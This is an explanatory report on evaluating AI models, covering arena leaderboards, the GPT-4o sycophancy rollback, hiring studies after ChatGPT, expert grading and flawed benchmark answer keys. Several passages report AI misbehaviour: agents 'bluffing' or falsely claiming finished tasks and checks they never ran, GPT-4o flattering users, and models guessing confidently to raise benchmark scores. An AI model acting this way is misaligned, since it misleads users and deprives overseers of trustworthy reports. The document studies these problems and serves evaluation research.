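Singh and colleagues demonstrated the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and several other models ranked between them. The researchers also estimated by simulation that testing ten versions could raise the best score by about 100 points. That figure is probably too high for most developers. If ratings follow a bell curve, a gain that large requires the versions' ratings to have a standard deviation of about 65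 points, which is a lot for variants of a single model.

Companies with many models on the site also received more data from it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received around a fifth of all the contest data, while 83 open models together received about 30 percent. To test how much this data could help, they trained a small model on different mixtures of text. Without arena data, the model won 23.5 percent of its comparisons on ArenaHard, a benchmark that uses questions from the arena and an automated judge. When arena data made up 70 percent of the mixture, it won 49.9 percent. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, did not improve. The model may have learned to produce the kind of answer the judge picks, or it may have become better at everyday questions, which MMLU doesn't test.

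In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena said it planned improvements but disputed several of the paper's claims. It argued that private testing helps developers find out which version people prefer, that every developer can ask for it, and that new votes keep correcting a model's rating after release. It also pointed out that ArenaHard has no human voters, so a gain there isn't a gain on the leaderboard. Singh and colleagues had proposed limiting the number of private versions and permanently publishing all their scores. LMArena replied that it made no sense to publish scores for models the public couldn't use.

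LMArena's point about new votes is a good answer to concerns about luck, but not to selection for style. Publishing every private score wouldn't prevent that selection either, but it would show customers how many attempts a developer needed.

### Arena's newer measures

In July 2026 Arena added a ranking that takes accuracy into account. A system splits the answers in a sample of contests into separate claims and keeps those that it can check on the web. AI agents then search for evidence and estimate the probability that each claim is true. For each contest, the difference between the two answers' average probabilities gives a result between 0 and 1:

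$$\text{result for A} = \text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{\bar{p}_A - \bar{p}_B}{T}\right)$$

Here *p̄* is the average probability for each answer, and *T* sets how decisive a given difference is. Arena fits one set of ratings to both these results and the visitors' votes, with a default weight of 25 percent on accuracy. If only one answer makes checkable claims, it ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false. A model therefore can't lose accuracy points by declining to answer, although it will probably lose votes.

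Arena had checked more than two million claims by the time of the launch. In ordinary chats, 87 percent of claims were true and the average answer contained about five claims, or roughly two false claims for every three answers. Chatbots that search the web were slightly more accurate, with 89 percent of claims true, but they made nearly ten claims per answer, so their average answer contained about one false claim.

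Vote ratings and accuracy were only weakly and positively correlated across models. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight. The leaders on any measure usually do less well on a second, weakly related one, so this isn't evidence that voters prefer false claims. The trend over time is more worrying, because vote ratings had risen for nearly every developer but only OpenAI's flagship models had become steadily more accurate. Google's most accurate models were still the Gemini 2.5 series, from 2025.

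The method has its own weaknesses. A trivial claim counts as much as a crucial one, and an answer can score well if it makes one safe statement and omits what the user needed to know. The checkers are themselves AI systems, though Arena calibrated them on claims with verified labels. Still, the ranking would penalise an answer with a false claim about cake pans even if the visitor had voted for it. Arena introduced the ranking as an option that visitors have to switch on, and describes it as a way to measure errors directly instead of treating style as a warning sign of them.

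Arena also ranks AI agents, which carry out longer jobs such as writing software or researching a report. It assigns models to these sessions at random and compares the outcomes. Angelopoulos described this as a way to evaluate "objective task completion", but three of the five signals in the first version depended on users' reactions. These were whether users clicked to approve the work, praised it more than they complained, and accepted corrections. The other two, taken from computer logs, were how quickly an agent recovered from a failed command and whether it tried to use tools that didn't exist.

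Approval is an especially weak measure when an agent exaggerates what it has done. Arena found that agents sometimes presented partly finished jobs as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who believes the bluff may well click to approve.

In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which compares 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions. It checks for "deceptive completion", in which an agent falsely claims to have finished the task. It also covers actions the user didn't ask for and facts or statements attributed to the wrong source, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家, in *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena reports that even the leading models sometimes claimed to have carried out checks they never performed. Such claims can be easier to verify than facts about the world, because the session record shows which commands the agent ran.

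### The GPT-4o update

Developers also measure user approval inside their own products. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model most people used in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. On Reddit, one user shared a reply in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell excrement on a stick "genius" and encouraged a $30,000 investment.

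This is flattery, which AI researchers call *sycophancy*, and it differs from fluency. A fluent answer reads well to any reader, while a flattering one agrees with or praises a particular user and can be short and badly written. Both can win approval without being accurate. The update therefore shows how approval can mislead a company, but it isn't evidence about headings or smooth prose.

OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (29 April) blamed too much attention to short-term feedback, and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May) gave more detail about the training. The update had combined several changes, including an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check, and that the clicks had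 probably made things worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

An example with invented numbers shows how a modest change of weights could make training favor flattery. Suppose a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main reward and gains 2 points on the reward from clicks. If clicks have a weight of 20 percent, the net change is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4, so training discourages the flattering answer. At a weight of 40 percent, the net change is +0.2, and training makes flattery more likely.

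OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The company didn't report an experiment that removed only the clicks, so their contribution to the problem is unknown.

The decision to release the update is better documented. The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. In A/B tests, which compare how different groups of users respond to different versions of a product, the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were mostly concerned about its tone and didn't specifically report sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable test results than to the testers' impressions and released the update. It later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

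The A/B tests may have measured users' preferences accurately. But users who liked being told their plans were excellent may not have tried those plans yet, so adding users to the test would only have measured more precisely how much people liked the praise.

On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. In its first account, it promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction when using their feedback. It later promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to stop a release, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try new versions early and announce even small updates.

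### Whether users come back

Companies often measure longer-term satisfaction by retention, the share of users who return after a day, a week or a month. In November 2025 Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* that retention had played a part in the April release. OpenAI had tested several versions of the update and chose one that employees called HH, because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily. The team responsible for the model's behaviour thought something was wrong with HH, but the company released it anyway.

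There is a reasonable case for using retention, because it gives people time to discover mistakes, which a click straight after reading doesn't. A user whose code fails or whose cake overflows may try another chatbot the next day. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published in August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people had got what they came for. It also paid attention to whether they returned, which it took as a sign that the product was useful.

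However, retention can only reflect errors that users eventually notice, and people may also return because they enjoy the conversation. In the test of HH, retention and flattery rose together. This was one short test, so users might have tired of the praise later. Still, the results favoured a model that OpenAI withdrew within days.

The commercial pressure continued after the rollback. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users objected that OpenAI restored the old model for paying customers within days. Some missed its warmth, and others had built their work around it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the newer, safer version wasn't connecting with users. One goal in an accompanying memo was to increase daily users by 5 percent by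 the end of the year. Either better answers or a friendlier tone could help meet that target.

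## Market studies: hiring, publishing and office work after polish became cheap

Labour markets are a good place to see whether buyers keep rewarding good writing after language models have made it easy to produce. An employer who hires someone because of a well-written application usually finds out before long whether that person can do the job, whereas someone who likes a chatbot's flattering answer may never learn that it was bad advice. Spence's signalling theory predicts that buyers will stop rewarding good writing once it no longer separates able applicants from less able ones. Most of the evidence is about people's ability or the merit of their work, so it bears on factual accuracy only indirectly.

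### Proposals for coding jobs

On Freelancer.com, employers post small jobs, and workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in April 2023 the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal for a particular job in one click. Employers can't see which applicants used the tool.

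Galdin and Silbert measured how well each proposal responded to the job by having a language model, Llama 4 Maverick, give it 0, 1 or 2 marks on each of nine criteria. Five were about tailoring, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general quality: relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. Tailoring marks counted double, but a proposal got no tailoring marks if it was nearly identical to another by the same worker.

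$$\text{score} = \frac{18}{28}\,(2 \times \text{tailoring marks} + \text{general marks})$$

A perfect proposal scores 18, with 10 marks for tailoring and 8 general marks. On a small sample, the model's marks matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' marks matched each other.

The researchers then estimated how an application's score and price affected its chance of winning the job, allowing for the worker's reputation, country and how quickly they applied. Before ChatGPT, each extra point raised the log odds of winning by 0.0967, and each extra dollar lowered them by 0.0105. An extra point was therefore worth about $9.20 to the employer (0.0967/0.0105). The dollar values below cover only applications that the employer probably looked at, and the last row covers only workers who got the job.

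| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 3.0 | 4.6 |
| Value of one extra point | $9.20 | $3.30 |
| Value of one extra standard deviation | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Rise in five-star completions per extra point (percentage points) | 1.7 | 0.0 |

An extra point in a proposal's score lost almost two-thirds of its value, and an extra standard deviation lost 42 percent. The second fall is smaller because the scores had become more spread out. Proposals still differed, but a better one no longer meant the worker was more likely to do the job well.

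Before AI writing tools, a tailored proposal was a sign of a worker's effort, because tailoring took work. Workers spent an average of about a minute and a half reading a job post and applying. The same worker's proposals scored higher for tailoring when the worker took longer, and workers who took longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. Proposals from the site's AI tool averaged 11.9 points, and those that took longer tended to score lower.

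Before ChatGPT, an extra standard deviation in tailoring marks alone was worth $26.92 to employers, compared with $6.58 for general marks. Employers were apparently paying for signs that the worker had read the job post, and much less for clear English or a professional tone. The signal that lost its value was therefore mostly evidence of effort, which is only partly a matter of presentation.

Other changes may have contributed to the fall. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. But the timing is consistent with language models having contributed. Before ChatGPT, three extra points were associated with a 30 to 40 percent higher chance of winning the job. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 percent after the site introduced its own tool.

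### Who would gain and lose work

Galdin and Silbert also built a model of the market as it was before ChatGPT. Workers in the model differ in ability and in how costly it is for them to take on a job, and more able workers find it easier to write a good proposal. The researchers inferred ability and cost from the prices workers asked for and the time they spent applying. They then simulated the same market with proposals that contained no information about ability.

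In the simulation, employers hired workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and those from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, and workers as a group were 4 percent worse off. Employers were better off by less than 1 percent, because lower wages made up for weaker hires.

Able workers lost out partly because they tended to have higher costs, a disadvantage once employers relied more on price. The hiring rate fell most, by 24 percent, for workers in the top fifth of both ability and cost. Employers could still see each worker's reputation and country, but this explained only about 3 percent of the variation in ability.

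The simulation shows what would happen if proposals became useless, but in 2024 employers still gave them some weight. It also leaves out any new methods employers might adopt to test applicants. "Ability" here is inferred from workers' behaviour, since nobody tested them directly.

### What happened when the site launched its tool

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examined the launch of the same tool using 5.8 million applications from January to September 2023. It measured tailoring by how much a cover letter's wording overlapped with the job post, giving more weight to uncommon words. This is cruder than having a language model score the letters, but it avoids the risk that a language model will favour text written by another.

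Only members on certain plans could use the tool, so the researchers could compare workers with and without access. Access raised tailoring by 19 percent on average, and by more for workers whose earlier letters had been generic. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback, meaning a private message from the employer, by 0.38 percentage points from a base of 7.4 percent, a relative gain of about 5 percent. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Cui and colleagues call this result only suggestive, because it isn't robust to plausible differences in how the two groups would have fared without the tool.

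The evidence that employers discounted tailored letters is much stronger. After the launch, the link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent, and the link between tailoring and job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks weakened by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for letters written without it, so workers who still tailored their letters by hand also got less for their effort.

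Employers who had hired on the site before the launch discounted tailoring by 51 percent, compared with 29 percent for those who hadn't. This resembles Unkelbach's experiment, in which people learned from feedback to distrust easy-to-read statements. But few employers on the site hire repeatedly, so most had little chance to learn from a bad hire. Some may just have noticed that their applicants' letters had suddenly improved.

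There is only weak evidence that early users gained until employers caught on. The estimated gain in callbacks was positive in the first two months but very uncertain, and employers were already giving less weight to tailored letters in the first month. ChatGPT had also been available for almost five months when the tool came out, so some letters from the "before" period were probably AI-written. The total fall since 2022 may therefore be larger than 52 percent.

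### Better letters, but no more interviews

In *Labor market signals*, Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026) recruited 137 students at two Dutch universities to write cover letters for entry-level jobs at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. They let one randomly chosen group use ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, and blocked it for the rest. Recruiters from the four companies graded the letters without knowing about the two groups.

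Access to ChatGPT improved the letters by a little over 0.2 standard deviations, moving an average letter from the 50th to about the 58th percentile. It helped weaker applicants most. But recruiters were no more likely to say they would interview the applicant. According to Abbas Nejad and colleagues, recruiters cared most about the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity, and ChatGPT improved neither. It mainly helped with standard parts such as the introduction and conclusion, although students repeatedly asked it for help with the section on motivation. It cut grammatical mistakes by 39 percent, but its longer words made the text harder to read. Oppenheimer's readers also reacted badly to long words.

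The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on interviews, and it measured recruiters' stated intentions instead of actual invitations. The version of ChatGPT the students used is also long out of date, and a newer model might do better with the section on motivation.

In a second experiment, 401 recruiters read some of the same letters. Telling them which letters had involved ChatGPT did not change the average rating, but it raised the ratings of the best letters written without it. When recruiters had to guess which letters had involved ChatGPT, they did no better than chance. Good writers can therefore benefit from avoiding AI only if recruiters know they did.

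### Telling experts from non-experts

The Dutch study didn't test whether recruiters could still identify the strongest applicants, but *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) tested something close to this with 343 writers and 801 evaluators in 2023. Writers who had worked in data science or management consulting wrote job applications, and entrepreneurs in retail or education wrote pitches to investors. Each wrote one text in their own field and one in a field where they had no experience, then revised both with ChatGPT available. Evaluators who knew the field read eight texts each and estimated the probability that the writer had experience in it. They knew which texts had involved ChatGPT.

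Texts written with ChatGPT got slightly higher ratings and differed less in quality. Evaluators put the average chance that the writer was an expert at 45 percent both with and without ChatGPT, so they were not simply fooled. Columbia Business School, where two of the three researchers work, summarises the main result as a 4 to 9 percent drop in the ability to tell skilled candidates from less-qualified ones.

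The result is weaker than that summary suggests. The study scored each estimate by its squared error, the square of the difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 for an expert, 0 for a non-expert). The average rose only from 0.30 to 0.31, which could easily be chance. The 9 percent figure comes from the logarithm of the squared error, which gives a lot of weight to estimates that are almost exactly right. With ChatGPT, the share of estimates in the most accurate category fell from 22 to 19 percent, and the share in the least accurate category fell from 17 to 16 percent. Evaluators therefore became more cautious. The 4 percent figure measures this loss of certainty more directly.

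Evaluators were also not very accurate to begin with. Half the texts came from experts, and answering "50 percent" every time would have given an average squared error of 0.25, lower than the evaluators' error in either condition. They could tell a little from the text, but they were more confident than that justified.

ChatGPT had the opposite effect for writers from countries where English isn't a main language. Among these writers, it improved experts' texts more than non-experts', and evaluators' errors fell by about 16 percent on the logarithmic measure. The researchers suggest that experts knew enough of their field's English vocabulary to get more out of ChatGPT. Spence's model allows for this, since a signal can stay informative if a new tool helps able people more than others.

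AI can help the applicant who uses it and still make everyone's writing less informative, so these studies conflict less than they seem to. Their results also depend on what the tool improves and what the reader knows. ChatGPT didn't improve the parts of the Dutch students' letters that recruiters cared about most. Cowgill and colleagues told their evaluators about ChatGPT, so the evaluators could allow for it. Employers on Freelancer.com had to discount every tailored letter because they couldn't see who had used the tool.

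### Scientific papers

Scientists also judge papers partly by their writing, especially when they have too many to read closely. In *Scientific production in the era of large language models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) searched the abstracts of about two million preprints (papers posted online before peer review) for word patterns typical of AI. After researchers apparently started using AI, they posted between a third and 60 percent more papers, depending on the preprint site.

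Among papers with no sign of AI, those with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a journal or at a conference. This pattern reversed among papers with signs of AI, so an editor who still treats complex writing as a sign of good research could be misled.

Publication is an imperfect measure of merit, however, because it depends on reviewers who also read the prose. If reviewers came to dislike writing that sounded like AI, the relationship could reverse even if the research was just as good. The detection method also misclassifies some papers, and researchers who rely heavily on AI may differ from others in ways that affect publication.

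An experiment can avoid some of these problems by changing the writing while keeping the research the same. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 readers with machine learning expertise three abstracts for the same paper: the original, a language model's edit of it, and a new one the model wrote from the full paper. Readers couldn't reliably tell which was which, but they rated the edited abstracts best for clarity, conciseness and trustworthiness, and the wholly AI-written ones worst.

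Editing an abstract may well make it clearer, so a higher rating for clarity could be deserved, but editing can't make the research more trustworthy. These readers were still rewarding polish years after ChatGPT's release, unlike employers on Freelancer.com, who had money at stake.

### Polished but empty office work

Office workers often have to use whatever a colleague sends them. In *AI-Generated "Workslop" Is Destroying Productivity*, Niederhoffer, Kellerman and colleagues (2025) used "workslop" to mean AI-generated material that "masquerades as good work" but lacks the substance to move a task forward. An example might be a well-formatted report that leaves out the information its reader needs. In their survey of 1,150 full-time employees in the United States, 40 percent said they had received workslop in the past month. Respondents estimated that each case took them almost two hours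 to deal with.

The researchers used respondents' salaries to estimate the cost at $186 a month for each affected employee. For a company of 10,000 people, of whom 41 percent are affected, this comes to 4,100 × $186 × 12, or about $9 million a year. About half the recipients also said they now considered the sender less creative, capable and reliable. Polished work may therefore do some harm to the sender's reputation once colleagues discover that it has little substance.

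All these figures depend on respondents' memories and interpretations. Respondents had to decide whether a document was AI-made, which the recruiters and scientific readers couldn't do reliably. They may have blamed AI for a person's bad work, and they can't have counted polished documents whose faults they never noticed. Offices also produced empty reports before ChatGPT, and a single survey can't show whether there are more of them now. BetterUp, which ran the survey with Stanford's Social Media Lab, sells coaching to employers and has a commercial interest in workplace problems that training might solve.

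### What buyers use instead

After the AI tool appeared on Freelancer.com, the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks grew 22 percent stronger. Cui and colleagues found no change over the following five months in wages or in the share of jobs that employers filled or workers completed. These results suggest that employers partly replaced cover letters with reputation as a way to choose workers, but they don't show that the people chosen were equally able. Even in Galdin and Silbert's simulation, where proposals lose all their value, the share of jobs filled falls only from 40.9 to 40.2 percent, and most of the change is in who gets the work.

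Relying on reputation also makes it harder for even able newcomers to get started. In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10 percent of a job before offering the rest. The article also recommends live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs. These methods take more time than reading a letter, so employers lose time when letters stop being a useful signal, even if they aren't fooled. In the experiment by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators said they would pay about $37 for a background check or market research when the writer hadn't used ChatGPT, and about $2 more when the writer had.

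Visitors to an AI arena have fewer reasons to become sceptical of polish. The models are anonymous, so visitors can't go by reputation, and they lose nothing by choosing a wrong answer. AI companies still find these votes worth paying for. A company choosing a chatbot for its own work is in a better position, because it can give each model a small part of the real job and check the results.

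## Expert grading and answer keys: measuring accuracy directly

A company testing a chatbot on part of a real job needs someone who can tell whether the work is right. To measure accuracy, researchers can use expert graders or answer keys, but experts also care about presentation, and an answer key can contain mistakes or reward guessing.

### What checkers found

In the best-known early audit, Samia Kabir and colleagues at Purdue University checked ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions from Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help each other. They found incorrect information in 52 percent of the answers and considered 77 percent too wordy. Twelve programmers then compared some of ChatGPT's answers with human ones. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35 percent of the time and missed nearly 40 percent of its errors. In interviews quoted in Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers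 most of the time* (2024), the programmers said they found the answers convincing because they were polite, thorough and written in a textbook style.

Programmers in this study chose the human answer almost two-thirds of the time, so the study doesn't show that they prefer wrong answers, though it is sometimes read that way. The share of errors they missed is more worrying, because they had some ability to check. The study tested a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so its error rate is now only of historical interest.

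Also in 2023, Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang audited four AI search engines that cite web pages. Human checkers found that the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences. The systems with less reliable citations tended to get higher marks for fluency and usefulness, so a reader who chose by apparent usefulness would have tended to pick the systems that were harder to check. The researchers suspected that some systems stayed close to the wording of their sources, which made their citations accurate but their answers less helpful. Four systems are too few to establish a general pattern, and a sentence without support can still be true.

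Newer models still give readers little warning of their mistakes. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), an audit from November, 75.3 percent of wrong answers contained no expression of doubt. Hedged answers were wrong more often than the others (64.0 percent compared with 40.2 percent), but hedges were too rare to be much help. Given one right and one wrong answer, a reader judging by hedging alone would pick the right one about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by guessing.

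Some questions in the audit left out essential context, such as which person or thing they were about. Models that answered these questions had to pick a meaning, and 52.0 percent of the answers were wrong. Only 27 of these 471 answers mentioned the missing context or stated an assumption. Error rates like these depend heavily on which questions the researchers choose, so they don't measure how often models are wrong in everyday use.

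### Professionals as graders

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest attempts to have professionals grade AI work. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote its 1,320 tasks, based on their own jobs in 44 occupations from law to nursing. For a public set of 220 tasks, other professionals in the same occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work and explained their choices. Claude Opus 4.1 came first among the seven models in the original test. Graders judged its work as good as or better than a human professional's 47.6 percent of the time.

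These experts graded appearance as well as accuracy. GPT-5 did particularly well on accuracy, including calculations and following instructions carefully, while Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. When GPT-5 lost to the human professional, the main reason was formatting errors. For the other models whose losses the researchers analysed, it was failure to follow instructions. Claude led on every type of file except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead. That fits the idea that appearance decided some contests, although the plain-text tasks also tended to come from different occupations.

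An experiment with GPT-5 gives a rough idea of how much formatting mattered. Over half of the model's PDFs had stray black squares, and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had glaring formatting errors. The researchers then instructed the model to turn each page into an image and inspect it, avoid unusual characters, keep the text concise and check its work for correctness. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with glaring errors fell to 64 percent, and graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often. Most of the instructions were about formatting, so formatting probably accounts for most of the gain, but the experiment didn't separate its effect from that of the extra checks on content.

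The graders were deciding which piece of work they would rather receive, which includes how it looks, so their attention to appearance was not a bias. A client who receives a report covered in black squares will send it back, however good the figures are. Someone who wants to know only about accuracy has to read the graders' reasons as well as the win rate.

A lost comparison can also mean different things. When other experts reviewed a sample of GPT-5's losses, they most often called its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29 percent as bad or catastrophic, with roughly 3 percent rated catastrophic, which covers mistakes such as a wrong diagnosis. In 23 percent of cases, they disagreed with the first grader and thought GPT-5's work was better.

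This kind of grading is expensive. An expert took 109 minutes on average to assess a piece of work on an unfamiliar task, which cost about $86 in wages. Each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. At that rate, grading one model would cost about $170,000 and take around 3,600 hours. The true time is probably lower, since experts should be faster when they see a task again, but experts this experienced may earn more than the median wages used in the estimate.

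Even with this much time, the graders agreed with each other only 71 percent of the time. The students who fact-checked arena votes for Chiang and colleagues agreed more often, though they spent only three to five minutes on each pair. Their pairs were easier to tell apart, while a whole report can be better than another in one respect and worse in a different one. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the experts 66 percent of the time, but the company doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

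Results also depend on the kind of work. For the Remote Labor Index, people compare AI work on real freelance projects, including animation, architecture and product design, with work by a paid professional. When the index was released, the best AI agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent.

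### A tie on benchmarks and a gap by hand

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has results from both methods for the same models. It compiles the Epoch Capabilities Index from other benchmarks. It also gives models tasks from its own staff's jobs and grades the work by hand against the criteria it uses for employees. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in areas such as graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It attempted each task once, without human help.

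The next month, Hong (2026) reported new results in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* The two models were roughly tied on the index, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, Claude Fable 5.2 scored about 82 percent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 percent. None of the six models evaluated met the standard for employees on any task.

With so few tasks, part of a gap like this could be luck. Suppose there were again 11 tasks, and the difference between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks. The standard error of the average difference would be about 7.5 points, so a gap of 17 points would be unlikely to arise by chance. With a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and chance would be a reasonable explanation.

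GDPx, another test built with specialists, gave a different result. It comes from the research firm SemiAnalysis and has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, though they considered it poor at software engineering. The two results are compatible because a model can be better at one organisation's work and worse at another's. Epoch's criteria also include its house style for charts and articles, which other employers may not share.

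A percentage score can make unfinished work look closer to acceptable than it is. In the October round, the two leading models each met 65 percent of the criteria, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) point out in *We tried to automate Epoch* that their managers would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The criteria a model meets may also be the easy ones. For example, models were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into runnable experiments.

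Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks can make models look more capable than they are at work. For example, benchmarks often consist of tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them.

### Why answer keys reward guessing

Most tests with answer keys give a point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. "I don't know" therefore scores the same as a wrong answer, and a model can raise its score by making up answers, since some will be right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is one reason models still state falsehoods confidently even after developers have tried to train them not to. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its grading instructions could still lead to a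 higher score for a fair answer containing invented facts.

They propose subtracting points for wrong answers and telling the model how many. Let *p* be the probability that the model's best answer is correct. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and "I don't know" earns 0. Answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above 0:

$$p - (1-p)\,c > 0, \qquad \text{which means} \qquad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

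If the people who run the test want models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident, they set the right-hand side equal to *t* and solve for the penalty:

$$c = \frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 50 percent requires a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent requires 3, and 90 percent requires 9. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 75 percent, but its formula gives 0.75/0.25 = 3.) With a penalty of 3, an answer that is 75 percent likely to be right has an expected score of 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0, the same as not answering.

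Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions without guessing. The first leaves the other 40 unanswered. The second guesses on those 40 and gets 8 right, for a total of 68 correct answers and 32 wrong ones.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that declines | Model that guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | −28 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that guesses scores higher, although it has no more information and has given its users 32 false answers. Replacing preference votes with an answer key therefore doesn't remove the reward for unjustified confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that both push models towards confident answers, because developers train reward models on the choices of people who often prefer confident answers, then test the resulting models on benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

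Kalai and colleagues make a mathematical argument. They didn't train the same model under both scoring rules to see how much less it would make up, so the size of the effect in practice is unknown. The right penalty also depends on the purpose, since a wrong answer about medication does more harm than one in a pub quiz, so they want each question to state its threshold. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model will look best under one choice and a bold model under another. They also suggest adding penalties to tests that developers already compete on, because developers could ignore a separate test for made-up answers.

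One test in current use, AA-Omniscience, subtracts points for errors. The company Artificial Analysis released it in November 2025, and it asks 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. A model's score is the percentage of questions it answers correctly minus the percentage it answers incorrectly, so the penalty for an error is 1 point and the confidence threshold for answering is 50 percent. In the first results, only three models scored above zero. The DeepSeek agent's chatbot in RSI Arena ended with a score of −64, the same as a model that answered every question and got 18 percent right.

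A model that declined every question would score 0 and beat it, but would be useless to someone who needs answers. The score is therefore best read alongside the plain percentage of correct answers.

### Keys that are wrong or incomplete

SWE-bench Verified, once the most widely quoted test of AI programming, shows how an answer key can fail. It has 500 tasks based on real problems in open-source software. A program applies the model's changes to the code and runs a set of tests, and the model gets the point only if they pass. This version is called "Verified" because OpenAI hired professional developers to remove faulty tasks before publishing it in 2024.

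In February 2026 OpenAI announced that the benchmark was no longer a good measure of the best models. It had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that in at least 59.4 percent of them, or about 82, the tests rejected working solutions. Some tests required details that the task description didn't mention, such as a particular function name. Because OpenAI chose tasks that models often failed, the rate for the whole benchmark must be lower unless the other tasks were equally bad, but those 82 alone make up 16 percent of its 500 tasks.

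OpenAI also found evidence that models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training, which makes faulty tests more misleading. If a test accepts only one particular function name, a model that reproduces the original solution from training will pass, while one that solves the problem independently may fail. Among the best models, a higher score could then reflect better recall of training data.

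Such faults may be common. Mantell and Stewart report that Epoch reviewed eight more benchmarks in October 2026 and rated one as verified and three as flawed. For the other four, it didn't have enough information to decide.

An answer key can also be correct but leave out something important. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a test of tax work, a client who moved out of her flat in August 2024 wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. A tax exemption on up to $250,000 of profit requires her to have lived there for two of the five years before the sale, and an AI agent correctly concluded that she would meet this requirement on either date. But it didn't mention that she would stop meeting it around the end of August 2027, so she could lose the exemption if the sale fell through and she waited too long. The agent would still get full marks from a key with the entry "either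 date". Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that simpler tests miss things, but the example is sound.

### Checking claims and using rubrics

A long answer can contain dozens of statements, and no answer key can list every correct way to write it. Researchers have two main ways to grade such answers without having an expert read each one. They can check the answer claim by claim, or have experts write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and use a model to judge which criteria the answer meets.

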